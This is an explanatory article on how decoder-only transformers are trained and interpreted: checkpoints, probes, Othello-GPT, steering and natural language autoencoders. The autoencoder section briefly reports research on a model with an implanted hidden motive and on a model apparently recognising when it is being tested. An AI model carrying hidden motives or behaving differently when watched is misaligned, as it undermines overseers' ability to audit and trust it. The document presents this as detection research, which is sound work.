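# How decoder-only transformers learn and what they represent: findings of interpretability research

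## What a decoder-only transformer computes and how its training is recorded

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Later designers kept only the decoder, and since 2018 OpenAI's GPT series and its many successors have made that version the usual design for large language models. Engineers choose the architecture, the text and the training rule, but they do not write down any grammar, facts or strategy for the model to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that this specifies how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out empirically what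 they have learned.

### From prompt to prediction

An English speaker continues the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Before a model processes the prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, this prompt has five. The embedding, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, gives each token a vector. These five vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later component adds its output.

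Any vector the network computes for a particular text is an activation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that stay the same from one text to the next. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of research models whose residual stream is 512 numbers wide in the 70-million-parameter model and 5,120 wide in the 12-billion-parameter model.

At this point the vector for "cabinet" contains nothing about "keys". Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

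$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{head}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much of position $j$'s value goes to position $i$. Both sums stop at $i$, which makes the attention causal: later tokens contribute nothing to earlier ones. If the scaled scores from "cabinet" back to the five tokens are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, the weights come out near 0.08, 0.56, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.21, and more than half of what this head adds at "cabinet" comes from "keys".

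The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. In many transformers, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia, Biderman and colleagues instead ran attention and the MLP in parallel, so both receive the same vector within a layer.

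The unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary entry, follows the last layer. A token's logit, or score, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final residual vector. In an example with invented values, a model has one parallel layer, one head, a residual stream of four numbers and only three tokens it can predict. Their unembedding vectors are (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5) for "are", (0.5, 1, 2, 0.5) for "is" and (0, 0, −1, 0.5) for "of".

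| Added to the stream at "cabinet" | Vector | Share of the "are" logit | Share of the "is" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attention head | (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| MLP layer | (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (2, −1, 0.5, 1) | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The logit for "are" is 2×1 + (−1)×0.5 + 0.5×2 + 1×0.5 = 3, and the logit for "of" is 0. Softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$, which gives 0.79 for "are", 0.18 for "is" and 0.04 for "of".

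Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each component's share of a logit separately, and much of interpretability relies on this. The calculation is slightly more complicated in real models because they rescale the stream before each layer and again before the unembedding, so each component's share depends on the size of the whole vector.

### What a training step changes

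The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. If the training text continues with "are", the loss is −ln 0.79 = 0.24. If it continues with "is", the loss is 1.74. One pass over a sequence can score every position because causal attention gives no position access to the token being predicted there. The targets are the inputs shifted by one token, which is why, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias*, Pythia's training sequences hold 2,049 tokens although the model takes in 2,048.

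A gradient step computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Here the slopes are −0.21 for "are", 0.18 for "is" and 0.04 for "of". The slope for each unembedding vector is its token's logit slope times the final residual vector. With a learning rate of 0.1, updating only the three unembedding vectors moves the logits to about 3.13, 1.39 and −0.02, and raises the probability of "are" from 0.79 to 0.82. A real step also changes the attention matrices, the MLP and the embedding, and averages the slopes over a large batch of text.

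This procedure does not determine what the residual stream represents. The loss depends on the model only through the output probabilities, and many different combinations of weights and activations produce the same probabilities. For example, doubling the final residual vector and halving every unembedding vector leaves every logit unchanged. Within limits set by the rescaling, the predictions also stay the same if the whole stream is rotated and every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it is rotated to match. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore need not mean anything.

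The model's strategy is also unspecified. It could predict "are" by tracking the grammatical number of the subject, by applying a cruder rule that any earlier plural noun calls for "are", or by recalling a memorised phrase. All three work equally well on this sentence. After "The key to the cabinets", the crude rule wrongly predicts "are", so training on enough varied text will penalise it. But the loss still has no term for how the model reaches correct predictions. The architecture and the data presumably make some solutions much more likely than others, but experiments are needed to find out which ones.

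### Ablation and activation patching

In some experiments, researchers only read a model's activations. For instance, they may train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property such as grammatical number from the activations. To find out whether the model's output depends on an activation, they have to change that activation and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Setting the attention head's output in the toy model to zero lowers the logits for "are" and "is" to 1.5 and 0.75, and the probability of "are" drops from 0.79 to 0.59, so the head mattered for this prediction. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement because the head may never normally produce anything near it. Part of the drop may therefore come from giving the rest of the network an input unlike any in training. For this reason, many researchers instead substitute the head's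 average output over many texts, which keeps whatever the head adds regardless of the text and removes only the part specific to this prompt.

A drop after ablation doesn't show what information the head was supplying. Activation patching gives better evidence of this. We run the model on a second prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and save the head's output at "cabinet"; suppose it is (−1.5, 1, 0, 0). We then run the original prompt again, replacing the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved vector. The logits become 0.5 for "are" and 1.0 for "is", so the model now prefers "is", although the prompt still contains "keys". The two prompts differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural, so the head's output must carry that difference to the prediction. If the second prompt had been an unrelated sentence, the patch would have changed many things at once, and the result would have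 been hard to interpret.

In the toy model, the patch doesn't change the MLP's output, because the MLP runs in parallel with the head. In a model with more layers, the later layers recompute on the altered stream, so the measured effect includes the resulting changes in their outputs. Researchers mainly find circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, by applying these interventions to one component after another.

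### Checkpoints and the public suites

All of this can be done on a finished model, but that shows only the result of training and not the steps that led to it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of training. It runs like any other model, so a researcher can repeat the same ablation on each checkpoint and find when the head began to matter. Most model releases do not allow this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on one that does, argues that final weights alone cannot support many kinds of research into how models behave.

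Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI, an open research group, built Pythia to study how language models change during training and across sizes. The original release has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each of the resulting 16 models has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Within each version of the dataset, all sizes saw the same data in the same order, and the released tools can reproduce the exact batch used at any step. Researchers can therefore check what text a model saw just before a change, and compare sizes trained on identical data.

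Early checkpoints are the feature of Pythia that later suites have been slowest to match. Pythia has eleven checkpoints from step 0 to step 512, a period that covers about 1.07 billion tokens. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which traced a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through ten checkpoints, reports that the first one available comes after 1 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 checkpoints therefore miss nearly all of the period that those eleven Pythia checkpoints cover.

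Pythia dates from 2023 and was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth as many as in a recent open training run. The 16-bit number format used in its training also has a known problem, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) runs every Pythia model at 32-bit precision.

A single run per size is another limitation, because any event in it might be an accident of the random starting weights or the order of the text. Van der Wal's team addressed this for small models with PolyPythias, which adds nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), changing the random seed that sets the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. That gives ten runs per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and ended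 as outliers in accuracy. A researcher with only one of those runs could not have known that it was unusual. Because of the cost of training, the suite stops at 410 million parameters, so the larger Pythia models still have one run each on a given version of the data.

The other main source is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints per model, one every 1,000 steps, and tools to recover which text each step used. OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025 (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026). With Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

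Olmo 3 is the newest pure transformer in the Olmo line. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 announced in March 2026, mixes transformer layers with recurrent ones, and Olmo-core 3, which Ai2 published in October 2026, is training software.

Olmo 3's training has three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then training on long documents. Each checkpoint's name includes its stage number. This matters because a change between checkpoints from different stages may come from the new data rather than from more training on the old data.

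### Converting steps to tokens

Some studies date an event by training step and others by the number of tokens seen. Converting steps to tokens requires the number of tokens per step, which differs between model suites. A Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, at every model size. Ettinger and colleagues used 4,194,304 tokens a step for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and twice that for the larger one. For the smallest OLMo 2, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* includes a checkpoint labelled "stage1-step20000-tokens42B", which works out at 2.1 million tokens a step.

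| Model | Tokens per step | Seen by step 1,000 | Seen by step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | 2.1 billion | 21 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | about 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 21 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,194,304 | 4.2 billion | 42 billion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8,388,608 | 8.4 billion | 84 billion |

Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* lists checkpoint names that include the training step but not the token count. These step numbers can't be compared directly with Pythia's, because by step 10,000 Olmo 3 7B has trained on twice as many tokens as Pythia.

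The spacing between checkpoints matters as much as the units. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M but only 20 for the larger models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens and reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens. At that spacing, a change that takes 4 billion tokens would look instantaneous.

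### Which models the evidence comes from

Checkpoints of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, are not public, and usually the final weights aren't either. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a how-to site, lists that month's new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as closed models, which outsiders cannot download. Companies that do publish weights generally publish only those of the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, without even its base model, the version before fine-tuning.

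Most findings about training therefore come from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A minority of studies use somewhat larger models; *What do Language Models Learn and When?* includes a 12-billion-parameter Pythia and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Olmo 3 allows the same work at 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues count two 70-billion-parameter models, Apertus and K2-V2, among the fully open ones. But running hundreds of checkpoints of that size takes a lot of compute. Comparisons between training runs with different random seeds, which would show whether a finding is a regularity or an accident of one run, only go up to 410 million parameters in PolyPythias.

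## Probing: what can be read from a model's activations

In the toy model of the previous section, an attention head copies the grammatical number of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", and the final residual vector there comes out as (2, −1, 0.5, 1). For the prompt with "key" it comes out as (−1, 0, 0.5, 1). Someone who had seen a few such vectors could tell singular from plural without reading the prompt. A linear probe automates this. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed, collect activations for many prompts, label each one, and fit a classifier to the pairs. For a property with two values, the classifier is

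$$p(\text{plural}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is the activation and the probe learns the vector $w$ and the number $b$. With $w$ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and $b$ = −0.5, the probe gives a probability of plural of 0.82 for the first vector and 0.18 for the second. For a property with more values, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per value, and softmax replaces σ.

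Good accuracy on activations that were not used to fit the probe shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier of that kind can recover it. This accuracy does not establish two stronger claims that researchers often want to make: that the model uses the property, so that its predictions would change without it, or that the model computes the property by a particular method, such as working out the structure of the sentence.

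For example, in the toy model, all three unembedding vectors have 0.5 as their fourth entry, so anything a component adds to the fourth coordinate of the stream shifts all three logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that coordinate recorded whether the prompt began with a capital letter, a probe could read it perfectly even though the model would not use it. Similarly, a probe for grammatical number would, on most sentences, work equally well on a model that tracks the subject and on one that only checks for an earlier plural noun.

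Barez and colleagues say probing peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties present in activations. Many researchers now train the same probe on successive checkpoints, but this still shows only when a property became decodable.

### Probes that memorise words

Even decodability is hard to establish, because a probe learns from labelled examples, and part of its answer may come from that training rather than from the activations. For example, a classifier can usually recover the word "cabinet" from an activation at that word, and "cabinet" is nearly always a noun. A probe with enough parameters can therefore learn a lookup table from words to part-of-speech tags and score well even if the activations contain no grammatical information.

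Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Cabinet" might always count as a past-tense verb. No language model could have learned these assignments, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

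| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

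Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recover the word's identity there, rather than a better representation of parts of speech. ELMo is a recurrent network, so these numbers don't apply to current transformers, but comparing their layers by probe accuracy alone has the same problem.

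*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, whereas in the real task "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes it a rather unnatural comparison for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score on this measure, and researchers can see the difference without tuning the probe's size.

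Control tasks work best when the random labels match the particular shortcut a researcher is worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state recovers the answer when patched in. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled controls on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone does not explain the result.

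### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

A selective probe still only shows decodability. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by deleting the property from the activation and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. Given a probe direction $w$, the deletion is a projection:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Deleting one direction is rarely enough to remove a distinction. In the toy model, removing the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) turns the plural vector into (0, −1, 0.5, 1) and the singular one into (0, 0, 0.5, 1). These still differ in the second coordinate, so a new probe would still separate them. Elazar and colleagues trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe beat the majority guess. After a second deletion, both toy vectors are (0, 0, 0.5,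 1) and the logits for "are" and "is" are both 1.5. The model no longer favors the correct verb, so we can conclude that it was using the distinction between singular and plural.

Deleting many directions from a real model's activations does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They worked on BERT, a transformer that fills in words using the text on both sides. Its activations have 768 dimensions, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

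| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

The evidence is clearest for part of speech, where deleting the relevant directions lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for random directions. The dependency result is much weaker evidence than the drop to 7% suggests, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random lowers accuracy nearly as much. Phrase starts can be decoded, but deleting their directions did not lower the model's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much deletion lowered the model's accuracy.

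The finding about phrases comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.71% before any deletion. Deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.27%, so the model may use information about phrase ends slightly. The deletions also come at the end of the network and remove only what a linear probe can find. The model could have used a property in earlier layers, or could still represent it in a nonlinear form.

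### Othello-GPT

The full state of the world that a model ought to represent is easy to write down for a board game, but impossible for ordinary text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips every opposing disc trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. The model's input used only 60 distinct tokens, one for each tile a player can fill, and included neither the board nor the rules.

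After training on 20 million random legal games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out one of the four opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was then illegal 0.02% of the time.

Linear probes for whether each tile was black, white or empty had error rates above 20% at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

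Whether a linear probe could read the Othello board turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on the same model, while one for colour never got above 75.0%. A black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so no single direction separates black from white throughout a game. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is, which is presumably what the earlier probes had learned to do. A failed linear probe is thus weak evidence that a property is missing, since the researcher may have labelled the wrong version of it. Nanda and colleagues took their result as support for the linear representation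 hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions.

Both teams also tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the new board. The adjustment cut the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the model could not have relied on remembered games (errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06). Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the stream, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

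The board can be decoded from the model's activations, and the model uses it. Researchers still dispute how the model works out the board and whether it has anything like a coherent picture of the game. Lin and colleagues (2024), in a post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the model uses many separate rules, each covering a small patch of the board. One such rule might be that if a certain tile has just been played and two particular neighbours have particular owners, a certain disc flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues the search for neurons that implement such rules.

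Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the reverse if the model works out the board and then uses it to choose a move. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in endgames, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors, which suggests that the model uses both the shortcut and the board representation.

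*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) raises a more general challenge by pointing out that a model can nearly always choose a legal next step and still lack a consistent state. The paper's test compares whole sequences. A model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, but not after two that lead to different states. Transformers trained on taxi routes through New York City almost always produced valid turns, but the street map implied by their outputs contained streets that don't exist, and their routes broke down when the researchers forced detours.

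*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models from seven families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and compared their internal representations. It presents the similarities as more direct evidence for a world model. But similar collections of local rules could also produce similar representations, so the comparison does not clearly show whether the models learned a world model or local rules.

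Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "world model" should mean. Othello-GPT has one if the term means a representation of the board that causally affects the predictions, but the evidence suggests it doesn't if the term also requires a single general procedure for updating the board. This difference matters for predicting errors, because local rules can be accurate on nearly every position in training and still fail on unusual ones. The training data also matter. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe on it had an error of 9.4%.

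### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied linear probes to ordinary language models, mainly the Llama 2 family from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran place names through a model and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at each name's last token. They predicted dates the same way from historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. The probes predicted locations and dates well for inputs left out of the fitting, and nonlinear probes did little better.

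A probe that works on held-out names can't be just a lookup table of individual names, but it could still rely on a cruder shortcut. A probe that recovered only the country of each place and returned the middle of that country would capture most of the variation in world coordinates, because countries are further apart than the towns within them. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this by holding out whole regions. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, which suggests that part of the apparent map comes from the probe learning where to put each region.

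The results also do not show how much the model relies on coordinates when it answers a question about geography. It could instead use a stored association such as "Lyon is in France". Showing that it uses the coordinates would require interventions like those on Othello-GPT. Researchers would move the activation for Lyon along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers about distance and neighbouring cities change consistently.

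### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to label. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that needs no such list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It has two modules, both built from the model under study. The activation verbalizer is a full copy of that model. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it generates a description $z$. The activation reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and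 the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, and descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn higher rewards. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the descriptions were nonsense. So they first fine-tuned both modules on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and during reinforcement learning they penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

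The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the context, though sometimes only a little. For example, accuracy on a classification test with Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

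Some of the best evidence comes from cases that the researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers later found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd answers more often. This is evidence that the model uses the information in the description, as well as that the information can be decoded. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile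 and did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a test on a version of Haiku 3.5 with an implanted hidden motive. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, while an auditor with other tools did so in under 3%. The summary also reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

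However, the descriptions contain many false statements, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors can still lower the loss, because naming the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text concerns Korean history, which brings the reconstructor's output closer to the right activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, deleting true ones worsened reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones.

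*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its central objection. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, which is compatible with a wrong account of what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score descriptions. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored higher than fluent copies with a single claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Paraphrasing barely affected the scores, so a private code between the NLA's two modules does not explain the result.

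Denamganaï tested only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check, and the verbalizer, as a full language model, may infer things that the activation does not contain. In the hidden-motive test, the researchers built the verbalizer from the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the documents that had implanted the motive. The prompt for the initial summaries also asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", which presumably encouraged descriptions that sound like reports of thought.

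The evaluation-awareness figures have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the NLA measure falls when they make test prompts more realistic and rises when they push the activations towards a direction for being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation before they trust a finding. Others are trying to change the training. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that help distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones. To reduce false statements, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs.

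## Concepts as directions and shapes in activation space

The linear representation hypothesis, which Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello-GPT supported, is one of the field's core hypotheses in the survey by Barez and colleagues. It covers three claims. One is that a linear probe can read a concept along some direction. Another is that adding this direction to an activation makes the model behave as if the concept were present. The last is that concepts combine by addition, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum

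$$h\approx\sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. If this holds, the direction for "plural" is the same in a sentence about keys as in one about senators. Disc colour in Othello-GPT fails this test, since its direction reverses with every move. The directions need not be perpendicular, and they can't all be if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

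### Reading a concept and steering with it

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

Steering adds a direction multiplied by a number α, which sets the strength, to an activation. A direction that is perfect for reading a concept can be useless for steering. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and is (1, 1) when the subject is plural and (−1, −1) when it is singular. The later layers use only the second coordinate, and give "are" the probability $\sigma(2h_2)$, which is 0.88 for the plural and 0.12 for the singular. A probe with $w$ = (1, 0) classifies every activation correctly. Adding 2$w$ to the singular activation gives (1, −1), which the probe now classifies as plural, but the probability of "are" stays at 0.12. Adding the difference between the two activations, (2, 2), raises the probability to 0.88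 because it also changes the second coordinate. A real probe could easily rely on the wrong coordinate if the one the model uses is noisier, since it is trained only to separate the labels.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to separate true answers from false ones, then added a steering direction at the heads where the probes were most accurate. The difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better as this direction than the probe's own weights. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, the intervention raised the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the answers less informative. Strong steering also moves activations outside the range that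 the later layers were trained on, so its effects are rather weak evidence about what the model normally does with that direction.

### Days on a circle and character counts on a curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the weekdays in order around a circle, and the months too. A circle suits weekdays better than a single direction does. If a model placed Monday to Sunday at 0 to 6 along a line, Sunday and Monday would be furthest apart although they are neighbours, and three days after Saturday would be 8, which corresponds to no day. The researchers then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 problems about months, but only 29 of 49 about weekdays. When they moved an activation in Mistral or Llama to another point on the circle, the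 model's answer tended to change to match.

A circle suits any quantity that wraps around, such as the day of the week. Put day $d$ at the angle 2π$d$/7, so that its position is (cos 2π$d$/7, sin 2π$d$/7). Moving two days forward is a rotation by 4π/7, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. A fixed rotation is a matrix multiplication, but if the number of days varies, the model also needs products of sines and cosines, which take some nonlinear computation. The answer is easy to read off because the dot product of the result with each day's position is 1 for the right day, 0.62 for its two neighbours, and negative for the other four.

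A linear probe can therefore pick out Monday on this circle, using the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8. However, steering along that direction does not turn Thursday into Monday. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding Monday's position gives (0.10, 0.43), which is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday in angle and less than half as far from the centre as any day. Adding three times Monday's position gets the angle nearly right but puts the result more than twice the circle's radius from the centre. To turn Thursday into Monday, a researcher has to subtract Thursday's position as well as add Monday's.

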